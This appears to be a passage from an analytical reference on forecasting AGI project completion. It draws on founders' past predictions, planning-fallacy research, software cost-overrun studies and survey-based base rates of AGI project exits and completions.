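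The decade ended without AGI. Voss had a prototype that had done well in demonstrations and a commercial product that was moving away from AGI. His original forecast depended on getting enough funding, and whether he did is a matter of opinion.

In late 2024 the company returned to working on AGI. The team took its latest commercial system, removed the hand-written rules and specialised code, and added vision and other senses. The team has 12 people, most of whom have worked on the project for at least eight years. About half of them write lessons and tests for the system, which learns from examples and exercises much as a child would. Voss says the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old with less than ten person-years of effort, and that the team is working towards the level of a five-year-old.

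Voss's definition of success is better than most. The finished system must run on one ordinary computer and learn by itself to do any mental task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more material, help or time than the person would get. An examiner could turn that into a test without much difficulty. Voss gives little evidence for the system's current level. He says that the team checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but his article has no scores.

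Voss expects to finish his AGI system 18 to 24 months after about 50 more people join. If all 50 had started on 1 January 2026, the system would be due between July 2027 and January 2028. If nobody pays for them, the 18 to 24 months never begin, and the forecast can never be wrong. Because Voss gives a number of people, an outsider can see whether his condition is met, which isn't possible with Goertzel's "reasonable funding".

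Voss's plan also resembles Lenat's in that people first do a lot of patient work that they know how to do, and then the system starts to learn largely on its own, which nobody on the team has seen it do yet. Voss's team teaches the system by hand until it can "hit the books" largely unaided. Lenat's team typed in rules so that Cyc could eventually learn by reading. The methods are very different, and Voss would object that Cyc never learned from experience at all. But Lenat's team did the patient work for decades without Cyc reaching the second stage. A forecaster should therefore care less about whether Voss's system gets from age four to age five than about whether each new "year" takes less teaching than the one before. Voss says it does, and that the system learns more autonomously as it grows. Figures for the hours of teaching at each level would show whether he is right.

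### Dates that failed and dates that have held up

Many other people have predicted dates for human-level AI or something close to it. Some of the five predictions below look good so far.

| Who and when | Prediction | What the date refers to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, early 2000s | Its AI would exceed human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Its own project | Missed. It turned to AI safety research and is now called MIRI |
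| Henry Markram, neuroscientist, 2009 | A simulated human brain within ten years | His own project | Missed. His Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without one |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, more than a decade before 2023 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | The field | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer, 2023 | AGI in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | The field | Open |
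| Goertzel, January 2026 | AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematics problems in 2026 | The field | Correct |

Markram's project is a looser comparison than the others. He wanted to simulate a brain to understand it, and a working simulation might not have been AGI by most definitions. The project also missed his date even though it had far more people and money than a small team.

Legg's forecast has lasted best. Al-Sibai notes that Legg repeated it in late 2023, more than ten years after first making it. It initially seemed far too early to many AI researchers, but now looks almost cautious beside the claims, examined by AGI Society, that AGI had already arrived in September 2026.

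He can get only limited credit for this forecast, because a single outcome can't prove even odds wrong. AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2040 are both compatible with it. In his favour, he kept the same date for over a decade while other people moved theirs, and later events made it look more plausible. He was also forecasting the field as a whole and did not say that DeepMind would be the one to finish. DeepMind stopped being a small team after Google bought it in 2014.

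Both predictions in the table that founders made about their own projects failed, while the predictions about the field are either correct or still open. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the earlier point that a forecast about the field can come true through any team's success.

A founder can therefore have an excellent record of forecasting AI in general and a poor record of forecasting their own system. Goertzel was right about mathematics in 2026, which is some evidence that he follows the field well but very little evidence about when Hyperon will be ready.

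### The projects nobody remembers

A table comparing founders' dates with what happened omits failures that left no record, such as a team of five that worked for two years, ran out of savings and took its website down. Cyc's failure is well known because the project lasted forty years, cost $200 million and had a founder who liked giving interviews.

Even Cyc's record nearly disappeared. Cycorp took most of its public documentation offline between about 2014 and 2016, including tutorials and reference manuals. Liu had to rebuild the history from archived web pages, old talks and the recollections of former staff, which few people would do for a little-known project.

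The record leaves out the many AGI projects that closed early, so small projects probably look more likely to survive than they are. An outsider who knew only Cyc, OpenCog and Voss's company, which have each survived in some form for well over a decade, would think that AGI projects are very durable. The record also leaves out founders who gave cautious dates, or none, because nobody had a reason to write them down. This probably makes founders look more over-optimistic than they are.

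A company may also be sold before anyone finds out whether its project would have worked. Vicarious was trying to build AGI but was still some way from doing so when Google acquired it. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that Vicarious co-founder Dileep George now leads an AGI programme at the Astera Institute, a research organisation. Counting Vicarious as a missed date would be unfair, but leaving it out would hide the fact that acquisition is one of the most common ways for a promising small team to end.

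Even with better records, final dates couldn't show which founders forecast better than others. No small team has finished an AGI system, so every date that has expired is a miss, however carefully the founder worked it out. Smaller promises can show a difference, because some came true and some did not. Lenat got his million rules but not the learning by reading. Goertzel's team made Atomspace faster, but did not reach human-level AGI by 2021. Both teams were better at predicting what they could build by steady work than when the system would begin to learn for itself.

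### Was it the money?

Founders most often explain missed dates by saying that they did not have enough money. In 2020 Goertzel named funding and computers badly suited to AGI as the two main obstacles. Voss calls his team's small size "by far the biggest challenge" and sees no fundamental theoretical or technical problem in the way. In 2019 Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope.

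A lack of funding is a plausible explanation for a missed date. The organisations that have made the fastest progress in AI have also spent the most, and a dozen people can't run many experiments at once. But the explanation is also convenient, because it lets founders blame investors rather than their own design.

Cyc is the best evidence against the explanation that these projects lacked money. Lenat estimated in 1985 that he needed 150 person-years, and he eventually got about 2,000. A consortium of companies funded the work for the first decade, and government and commercial contracts funded it after that. Cyc still did not learn by reading, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle there.

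Lenat's experience may not apply to OpenCog or to Voss's system, because their designs are different and a system that learns might gain more from extra staff than one that people fill by hand. But it is a reason to doubt a founder's estimate. Voss says that no fundamental problems remain and that additional people will solve the rest. By 1990, Lenat believed that his team had cleared about 150 technical obstacles and only had to add more knowledge. Lenat knew his system as well as Voss knows his, but he was wrong by decades.

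Cause and effect are also hard to separate. OpenCog lost investors and developers, which must have slowed it down. But investors tend to leave when results are late, so slow progress may have partly caused the lack of money. An outsider who has the dates of funding rounds, departures and software releases can check whether the delays began before the losses. The founder's explanation is believable if the team was hitting its milestones until the money stopped, but not if it had already missed several while it was still funded.

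Voss says the commercial version of his company's technology has brought in more than $100 million. Most of this revenue may have gone on serving customers, but the company has still had more money than a garage start-up would. Earning it also took time away from AGI, because the staff who were writing rules for call centres were not working on AGI. It would help to know how many person-years went into AGI in each period. If progress was fast whenever the whole team worked on AGI and stopped whenever it turned to customers, Voss has a strong case for more funding. If the years of full-time AGI work also produced little, 50 more people may not help much.

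Goertzel himself has weakened the argument. In 2019 he agreed that powerful hardware was valuable for AGI but thought critics underrated what fundamentally better algorithms could do. If he is right, a team with better algorithms should be able to show some advantage on a small scale, without waiting for a large grant.

The next few years should provide a rough test of whether OpenCog's delays came from lack of money or from its design. Goertzel writes that George's programme at Astera has commitments of more than $1 billion, and that its mission statement reads almost like a paraphrase of what his OpenCog colleagues have argued. If the programme produces the sort of thing OpenCog had on its roadmap within a few years, such as a character that learns as a toddler does, lack of money would look like a much better explanation for the delays. If it spends heavily for years and has nothing of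 the kind, the design would look like the problem. The test is rough because Astera has different people and will make its own technical choices, and because one team's version of a sound general idea can still be flawed.

Voss's company could be tested more cheaply, without new investors. He says that the system already has the language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old, and that training it involved no cloud computing costs. An outside examiner could therefore spend a week with it on one ordinary computer. The examiner would teach it some invented words and a simple game, return the next day to see what it remembered, and then change the rules. A four-year-old could do much of this. If the system could not, the lack of 50 more people would not explain the failure, because Voss says the present team has already reached this level. A pass would support his account of the project's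 current state, but it would not show that 50 more people could take the system from there to adulthood.

To test the claim that money is the obstacle, a founder would have to state, before the money arrives, what result a given sum or number of staff will produce within a year. For example, the founder could predict that the system will perform at the level of a seven-year-old on a test that an outsider chooses. If the system falls short despite the funding, the founder will need another explanation.

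## Working out a base rate

No small team has finished an AGI system, so the founders' record can't show how late such teams usually are. Researchers have measured how late ordinary projects finish, and those measurements give a forecaster a first idea of how much to trust a predicted finish date. The next step is to find out how often AGI projects survive.

### How late ordinary projects finish

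In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none was above two and a half.

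He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had, he could not think of one that had taken less than seven years or more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and nobody used the textbook.

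Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it was as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the project's actual eight years fell within Fox's range of seven to ten, and he admits that Fox's informal survey didn't meet scientific standards. The bigger difference between the two forecasts was that the team had never considered that it might fail. Fox's answer amounts to a 40% chance of never finishing, almost no chance of finishing in the first seven years, and a 60% chance of finishing in the three years after that.

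A better-controlled study found the same optimism in people who were much closer to finishing. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. They also asked when that would be if everything went as well as it could, and if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

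| Forecast | Average | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 days | |

On average, the students took 64% longer than their best guess, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The 55.5-day average excludes four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was higher.

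The forecasts were still informative. Students who gave later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and outcome. If this holds for AGI projects, a founder who says 2028 probably has less left to do than a similar founder who says 2032, even if both dates are far too early.

In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people blamed earlier delays on outside causes that would not recur, much as founders blame a lack of funding. The optimism disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with the task in front of them. People who forecast someone else's work, however, expected it to take longer than it did. An outsider judging a small team may likewise be too pessimistic.

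People can underestimate how long a project will take even when they have built something similar before. Justin Rosenstein had already built one version of a work-planning tool at Google and another at Facebook before he co-founded Asana to sell one. He told Freakonomics, a radio show and podcast, that he and his co-founder had hoped to launch in about a year, but it took them three.

### What software projects add

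Software projects are closer to an AGI project than theses are, but the best-known statistic on their cost overruns is unreliable. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in its CHAOS survey that software projects overran their budgets by 189% on average. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could find no definition of that number. One Standish document applied it to completed projects that had run into trouble and then, a page later, to cancelled projects as well. A second document gave 189% as the total cost relative to the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. The group had also asked executives to "share failure stories", which would tend to fill the sample with bad projects, and it declined to explain its method.

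Three peer-reviewed surveys from the decade before found average cost overruns of 33% or 34%. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30–40%.

*Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) analysed 1,471 information technology (IT) projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. That average hides the extreme cases, one project in six, which on average ran 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule.

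The same pattern appeared in a larger sample. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared planned and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its managers had planned, but the mean was 1.8 times the plan. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. Costs at least doubled in 495 projects, about one in nine. The article reports this extreme tail as 26.5% of the observations, but *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the percentage is of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

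*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 kinds of project, including nuclear power and the Olympic Games, and IT has the most extreme tail of cost overruns. According to Percival's newsletter summary of the study, only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, but 18% went over by more than half, and those overran by 453% on average.

One possible cause is that the parts of a software system depend on each other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested this with a simulated project of 300 components. About half had no links to others, most of the rest had a few, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component was given an overrun, which spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. Most runs ended with modest overruns and a few with enormous ones, much like the real projects. The simulation shows only that such links could produce the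 pattern, since the researchers assumed that an overrun passes from part to part at full strength. The result is still a reason to worry about AGI designs in which memory, perception and reasoning all have to work together, because a flaw in the shared memory can delay everything else.

Time overruns tend to be milder than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for 962 projects, and the distribution of time overruns had a long tail, but a clearly thinner one than the distribution of cost overruns. They also cite a study of 106 software projects at one company, where projects took twice as long as planned on average and nearly seven times as long in the worst case.

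### Why these figures are too kind to an AGI project

Suppose the founder of Larch, the invented team of twelve, promises AGI in three years. Adding the usual 30–40% overrun for software projects would give about four years. That would be a very poor forecast, because the overrun figures come from projects that finished.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues left terminated projects out of their data, since organisations rarely keep final figures for them. A forecaster can therefore use the average overrun to estimate how late a project will be if it finishes, but not how likely it is to finish. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share records, and the researchers suspect that such firms run their projects better than most.

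The managers in these samples also knew that their task was possible. They were installing payroll, accounting and supply-chain systems like those thousands of companies already used. Their estimates covered grind, with perhaps a little insight. Larch has to do the grind and also discover how to make a machine learn as broadly as a person does, and it can't count the ideas it still lacks. Even among Fox's textbook teams, whose task everyone knew was possible, 40% failed to finish.

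So Larch needs a comparison with projects that might never finish.

### A rate for AGI projects

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and then decides where in that spread the new project belongs. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one. Planners first used the method in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh.

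For AGI, the best available class comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that has twice tried to list every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely, adding a database of companies and a site where programmers share code. It found 72 projects active in 2020. It also identified 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but were missing from the first list, which raised the 2017 total to 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020.

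Thirteen exits from 70 projects in three years is a loss of about 6.6% a year. The number of projects averaged about 63.5 over the period, or roughly 190 project-years. Thirteen exits in 190 project-years is a hazard rate of 6.8%, slightly above 6.6% because the group shrinks during each year.

None of the 70 completed an AGI system in that time. Dividing zero by 190 gives a completion rate of zero, but a short record with no successes does not prove that success is impossible. Statisticians have two simple ways to estimate a rate from such a record.

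The rule of three gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record. If the chance of completion is *p* per project-year, the chance of no completions in 190 project-years is (1 − *p*)^190. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%, which is close to 3 divided by 190. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one completion would have been above 95%.

To get a single estimate, a forecaster can start with a uniform prior, which treats every yearly chance of completion between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and then update on the 190 project-years without a completion. The average of the updated distribution is 1 divided by (190 + 2), or about 0.5% a year.

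A project that is still going will end either by completion or by exit. If both hazard rates stay constant, its chance of ever finishing is the completion rate divided by the sum of the two:

chance of ever finishing = completion rate ÷ (completion rate + exit rate)

The estimate of 0.5% gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 6.8), or about 7%. The upper limit of 1.6% gives 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 6.8), or about 19%. Real rates change as a project ages, so these figures are starting points.

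We can check the calculation by ignoring time. Thirteen projects ended, none in success. A uniform prior on the share of endings that are successes gives an estimate of 1 in 15, or about 7%. The 95% upper limit is about 21%.

This check also exposes a weakness in the method, because the answer depends almost entirely on the 13 exits and hardly at all on the number of project-years. If Fitzgerald and colleagues had found 100 exits and no completions, the same method would have given about 1%. The 7% is high partly because the survey covered so few endings, so it isn't evidence that one AGI project in 14 succeeds.

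### The projects that the survey missed

The exit rate of 6.6% is probably too low. Of the original 45 projects, 33 survived to 2020, compared with 24 of the 25 that Fitzgerald and colleagues added later. This is probably because people searching in 2020 mostly find projects that still exist. Fitzgerald and colleagues doubted that they had missed many defunct projects, because pages on the sites they searched tend to stay online after a project ends. But if the added projects had ended at the same rate as the original ones, there would be about nine exits alongside the 24 survivors, and the survey has only one.

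The original 45 are a fairer sample, because Baum listed them before anyone knew which would last.

| | All 70 projects | Original 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Exits by 2020 | 13 | 12 |
| Share lost per year | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Project-years | about 190 | about 116 |
| Completions per project-year (estimate / upper limit) | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.8% / 2.6% |
| Chance of finishing within ten years | 4% / 11% | 5% / 15% |
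| Chance of ever finishing | 7% / 19% | 8% / 20% |

The smaller group lost projects faster, but its estimated chance of finishing is slightly higher because 116 project-years without a success are weaker evidence of a low success rate than 190 are. Adding the about eight exits that the survey seems to have missed would lower the estimate for the whole group from 7% to about 5%.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also counted projects as active very generously, including any with a visible update in the previous three years, even if the update was only a blog post or the project had since closed. They listed both Cyc and Peter Voss's project as active in 2020, though each had turned to commercial work by about then. Both would count as exits here, because the definition includes a change of aim, although Voss's team later returned to AGI.

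Some projects never made the main list. GCRI's summary, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, describes its totals as a lower bound. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 without being publicly visible. They also excluded many others that claimed to be working on AGI but showed little further sign of it. A team that announces a date but publishes nothing could easily fall into this excluded group, for which there is no survival rate.

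Finally, the 190 project-years were not independent attempts. Some of the projects shared people, technology or parent organisations. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. More importantly, the projects may all have lacked the same idea. If AGI depends on an insight that nobody had in 2017, all 70 projects were going to fail until somebody found it, and several might then succeed within a few years. The upper limit of 1.6% is therefore less certain than it seems.

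### How the projects ended

The reasons for the exits help a forecaster decide which of these projects resemble the team in question.

| What happened | Projects active in 2017 but not in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The leader moved to other work | Alice in Wonderland, DeSTIN, DSO-CA, Icarus, MicroPsi |
| The leaders retired | SNePS |
| A larger company bought and dissolved it | Maluuba, bought by Microsoft |
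| Activity stopped, for no stated reason | AIDEUS, BasicAI, MLECOG, Real AI, SiMA, VICTOR |

At least six of the thirteen projects stopped when their leaders left. Joscha Bach left MicroPsi for a company called the AI Foundation. Claes Strannegård left Alice in Wonderland for Animats, another project on the list, and kept that one going. This suggests that a small team's survival can depend on one person, whatever the state of its design. It doesn't prove that the departures caused the closures, since people also leave projects that are already failing.

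Some projects on the 2020 list have also ended or changed. Google acquired Vicarious, the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, and Goertzel's team replaced OpenCog with Hyperon. These are among the best-known projects on the list, so a forecaster can't calculate a new exit rate from them, but they show how much the rate depends on the rules for counting. OpenCog and Hyperon count as one long-lived project if Hyperon is treated as a continuation, or as one exit and one young project if it is treated as a new system.

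A new survey could test these rates. If projects kept disappearing at 6.6% a year, about 48 of the 72 listed in 2020 would still be active at the end of 2026, compared with about 39 at the 9.8% rate of the original 45. If the survey found 60, AGI projects would be lasting longer than either rate implies, perhaps because investors became keener on AI. If it found 25, the chance of ever finishing would be lower than the table suggests.

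### Which class does the team belong to?

Different reference classes give very different forecasts for Larch.

| Reference class | Finished within three years | Ever finished |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects, if the plan is for three years | 20–40% | Unknown, because the data leave out projects that stopped |
| Fox's textbook teams | Close to 0% | 60% |
| AGI projects active in 2017 | 1% (upper limit 4%) | 7% (upper limit 19%) |

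The software figure is the share of projects that kept to both their planned effort and their schedule. It is the right starting point only if there is evidence that Larch has a design that works and just has to build it, as some founders more or less believe about their own systems. Otherwise, the AGI projects are the better match.

Even that class mixes different kinds of projects. Of the twelve that exited from the original 45, at least eight were university projects and three were company projects. Baum's list had 20 academic projects and 17 in companies, so about 16% of the academic projects and about 6% of the company projects exited each year. A university project can end when its professor retires or changes jobs, while a company can carry on under a new manager. Most teams that announce a date for AGI are companies, so the lower exit rate suits them better.

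The 17 company projects alone are too narrow a class for the statistics to mean much, a problem Flyvbjerg warned about. With three exits and no completions among them, the uniform prior would give a company a 25% chance of ever finishing, but that figure is high because there is so little data.

It works better to estimate the two rates from different classes. The exit rate can come from the companies, because they had some exits to count. The completion rate should come from all 190 project-years, because completions are so rare that every project-year helps. For a company, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 6.5), or about 7%. For a university project, with about 17 exits per 100 project-years, it gives about 3%.

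### Whether OpenAI and DeepMind count

The 2020 list includes OpenAI and DeepMind, which were then among the four largest AGI projects in the world. If either has finished since, the reference class now contains at least one success.

OpenAI's president has said he thinks AGI has arrived, but a question like the one written for Larch requires a published pass, so his remark does not count. Someone using a looser definition could reasonably count OpenAI as finished, and perhaps DeepMind too.

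If exits continued at the 2017–2020 rate, about 24 of the 72 projects would have ended by late 2026, bringing the total since 2017 to 37. A uniform prior in effect adds one completion to the forecaster's count.

| Completions counted by the end of 2026 | Estimated chance of ever finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 38 = 3% |
| OpenAI | 2 ÷ 39 = 5% |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 3 ÷ 40 = 8% |

Six more years without a completion lower the estimate from 7% to 3%, and counting both laboratories raises it back to about 7%. These changes matter less than one might expect because every figure in the table is low.

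It is less clear whether large laboratories such as OpenAI belong in the reference class. Leaving out the four largest projects raises the exit rate only slightly, from 6.6% to 7.1% a year, since 53 of the other 66 survived from 2017 to 2020. But if OpenAI counts as a completion, leaving it out removes the only one.

A fair base rate includes projects that were small when the forecast was made, even if they grew later. A forecaster asked in 2020 about a team of twelve should have left out OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already far larger, but a forecaster in 2012 should have included DeepMind, which was still a small company. Dropping it later because it had grown would exclude a team for doing well and make small teams' chances look worse than they are. But DeepMind did not reach its present position as a small team, so its record is relevant to a small team's chances only to the extent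 that the team might attract similar funding.

### The objection that a first success has no precedent

A founder may reply that none of this applies to AGI because it would be the first of its kind, as the first aeroplane was. A base rate from earlier attempts to build an aeroplane would have predicted failure right up to the day one flew.

Managers of ordinary projects argue this way too. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Cost overruns were about five percentage points higher for each extra point. For all 59 projects rated seven or higher, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse program because it was the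 first installation in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

An AGI founder has a much better claim to a ten than he did. Flyvbjerg conceded in 2006 that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new technologies. But data from easier projects can still help forecast an unprecedented one. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations, which no country had done on that scale. He took the known overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, on the assumption that nuclear work would turn out worse, and planned to raise the estimate as evidence came in.

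If 40% of textbook teams never finished, the chance that Larch never finishes should be at least 40%. If experienced software founders took three years to complete a one-year plan, Larch's three-year plan is unlikely to be more accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend breaking an unusual project into parts and looking for precedents for each. Larch could find many precedents for moving its code to new hardware or adding a camera, but none for building a system that learns any job unaided, so that part of its schedule deserves the least trust.

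The objection is stronger when it concerns the age of the evidence, because the survey period ended in 2020, before most of the progress described at the start of this reference. The completion rate for small teams could be higher now than between 2017 and 2020, and calculations from the old record cannot rule that out.

But even at a higher completion rate, many projects would exit before finishing. Suppose the true rate is now ten times the estimate, or about 5% a year. A project's chance of finishing would then be 5 ÷ (5 + 6.8), or a little over 40%. For even odds, completions would have to be as common as exits, at 6.8% a year. At that rate, the 70 projects active in 2017 would have produced about 13 finished AGI systems by 2020.

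## Judging how far along the team is

A forecaster who knows only that a team is an AGI company can start from the base rate, about a 7% chance that it will ever finish. To move far from that figure, the forecaster needs evidence of how much of the work the team has done. Some founders argue that testing the unfinished system, the obvious way to get this evidence, would reveal almost nothing until the system is nearly complete.

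### Why an unfinished system might look useless

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, observe that AGI researchers can name plausible tests for a finished system, such as earning a university degree, but can't agree on one for a system that is halfway there. Some think only a system well on the way to AGI could answer questions about any story or learn any video game from experience, while others think a clever specialised program could do either.

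Their explanation is that general intelligence may depend on many parts working together, which they call cognitive synergy. Suppose a complete system needs ten parts, such as several kinds of memory that each learn in their own way. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven.

They then compare the unfinished system with simpler programs. A part that has to work with nine others needs more flexibility than one that works alone, so it takes more effort to build, as Goertzel and Wigmore had found with OpenCog. A programmer who only wants a program that answers questions about stories can skip that extra effort, and the result will beat the six-part system at that task. If the same is true of every other task, an unfinished AGI system will lose each test to a program that is not a step towards AGI.

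They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI system may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain. They also wrote that they had proved nothing and would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of partial progress.

Brain injuries give the idea some support. Tom Michael, who assesses patients' mental abilities, commented under the article that damage to any of several brain areas can cause the same working memory problem, because all of them have to work together. But people with such injuries often keep many other abilities, so a mind missing one part can still do a great deal.

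Peter Voss similarly writes that an AGI system has to integrate learning, memory and reasoning deeply, with one shared way of representing knowledge. His system could therefore also look poor until late in the project, although he reports progress along the way.

### What years of silence are worth

Suppose a team needs ten parts and finishes one a year. The system will do very little for the first six or seven years, whether the design is sound or is wrong and the parts will never work together. If the design is sound, the system will show some impaired ability in the eighth year and work in the tenth. The table uses rough judgements of how likely each kind of project is to have shown outsiders nothing impressive so far.

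| End of year | Nothing to show, sound project | Nothing to show, doomed project | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

Six years of silence hardly change the forecast, because both kinds of project are almost equally likely to be silent. The founder can fairly tell investors that the missing results are no reason to lower their estimate, though they don't justify raising it either. An investor who accepts every step of Goertzel and Wigmore's argument should still put the team's chance at about 7%.

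From about the eighth year, the same argument counts against a team that has shown no results, because a sound system should be doing something by then. An outsider can ask the founder how many parts the design has, how many are finished, and after which one people should first see a result. The founder should answer in writing, because otherwise it is easy to claim later that the design has more parts.

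If the argument is right, it also makes the founder less likely to meet the schedule. When success requires all ten parts and each has an independent 90% chance of working well enough, the chance that they all do is 0.9^10, or 35%. If each part's chance is 80%, the overall chance falls to 11%.

The team, too, has less information than it may think. Goertzel wrote in the comments that developers can measure their progress if they assume their approach is right. They may know that the fourth part does what the plan requires, but they can't find out until much later whether the plan is right. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, warned in the same discussion that a team could get stuck with a system that works badly, that nobody understands, and that no small change improves. A founder might finish six parts without any warning that this will happen.

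### Where partial progress has been visible

Goertzel himself has helped publish intermediate goals. The OpenCog roadmap began with a toddler-level game character, and he was one of the twelve people who wrote the 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues. That roadmap lists 14 areas of ability, including perception, memory, planning and emotion. It suggests that doing well on varied tests in a quarter of the areas would be interesting progress, half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean the team was almost there. The group admitted this was not a rigorous measure. But if a system with six of its ten parts could hardly do anything, it would be odd to expect it to do well in half of the areas.

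The 2012 roadmap also describes a way to test for synergy directly. In one example task, a character learns to build a pyramid of blocks by imitation, rewards and spoken instructions. The examiner checks whether the character learns faster with the instructions than without them. This compares the system with itself, so it doesn't matter that a specialised block-building program would do better.

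An outsider could ask Larch for the same kind of comparison. If its system needs 12 attempts to learn a task with the language part switched on and 30 with it off, the parts are helping each other. If it needs 30 either way, they are not. A team that has finished most of its parts and sees no such benefit has a problem it can't excuse by appealing to cognitive synergy.

Language models are a more serious problem for the argument, because they have improved measurably at every stage. In 2011, a commenter asked about the Hutter Prize, which is awarded for programs that compress a large text. Goertzel replied that developers could make small gains by adjusting existing methods and that a human-like mind could make dramatic ones, but that progress in between "may not be feasible".

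Compressing text depends on predicting it, and language models learn by predicting the next word. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about that word. A perplexity of ten means it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Language models made the kind of steady progress that Goertzel had doubted was possible, on a task very close to the Hutter Prize's.

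A founder can reply that this makes only one route measurable. A small language model is a complete system that works less well than a large one, while half of a ten-part design may not work at all. Goertzel also doubts that language models will become AGI by themselves, so he could say that their scores measure progress towards something else.

The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that the difficulty of measuring progress might be intrinsic to general intelligence. Fifteen years of improving language models make it look more like a feature of certain designs. A founder who uses the argument now has to explain why this particular design gives no early results. Such a design also means that the team will find its mistakes later than its rivals can.

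### Why "80% done" can mislead

Founders often give a percentage when they have no test result, and so do leaders of large companies. In April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Kantrowitz published the interview in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, where Brockman also said that OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year. The models did get much better, and by September Brockman thought AGI had arrived. But the 70–80% was an impression, and an outsider could not have calculated a completion date from it.

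Even a careful count of tasks can give a false idea of how much is left. Suppose Larch starts the year with 40 tasks and has finished 30 of them, or 75%. During the year it finishes ten more but also discovers ten new ones, so it has now finished 40 of 50, or 80%. After another year like that, it will have finished 50 of 60, or 83%. The percentage rises every year, but there are always ten tasks left. The number of tasks Larch added last year is therefore at least as important as the number it finished.

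Counting the finished tasks on a list can also overstate progress, because some tasks take longer than others. If a project has five stages and each takes twice as long as the one before, the first four might take 1, 2, 4 and 8 months. After 15 months the team has finished 80% of the stages, but the fifth will take another 16 months. Developers often do the easier stages first, partly because they understand those stages better and partly because investors like to see progress.

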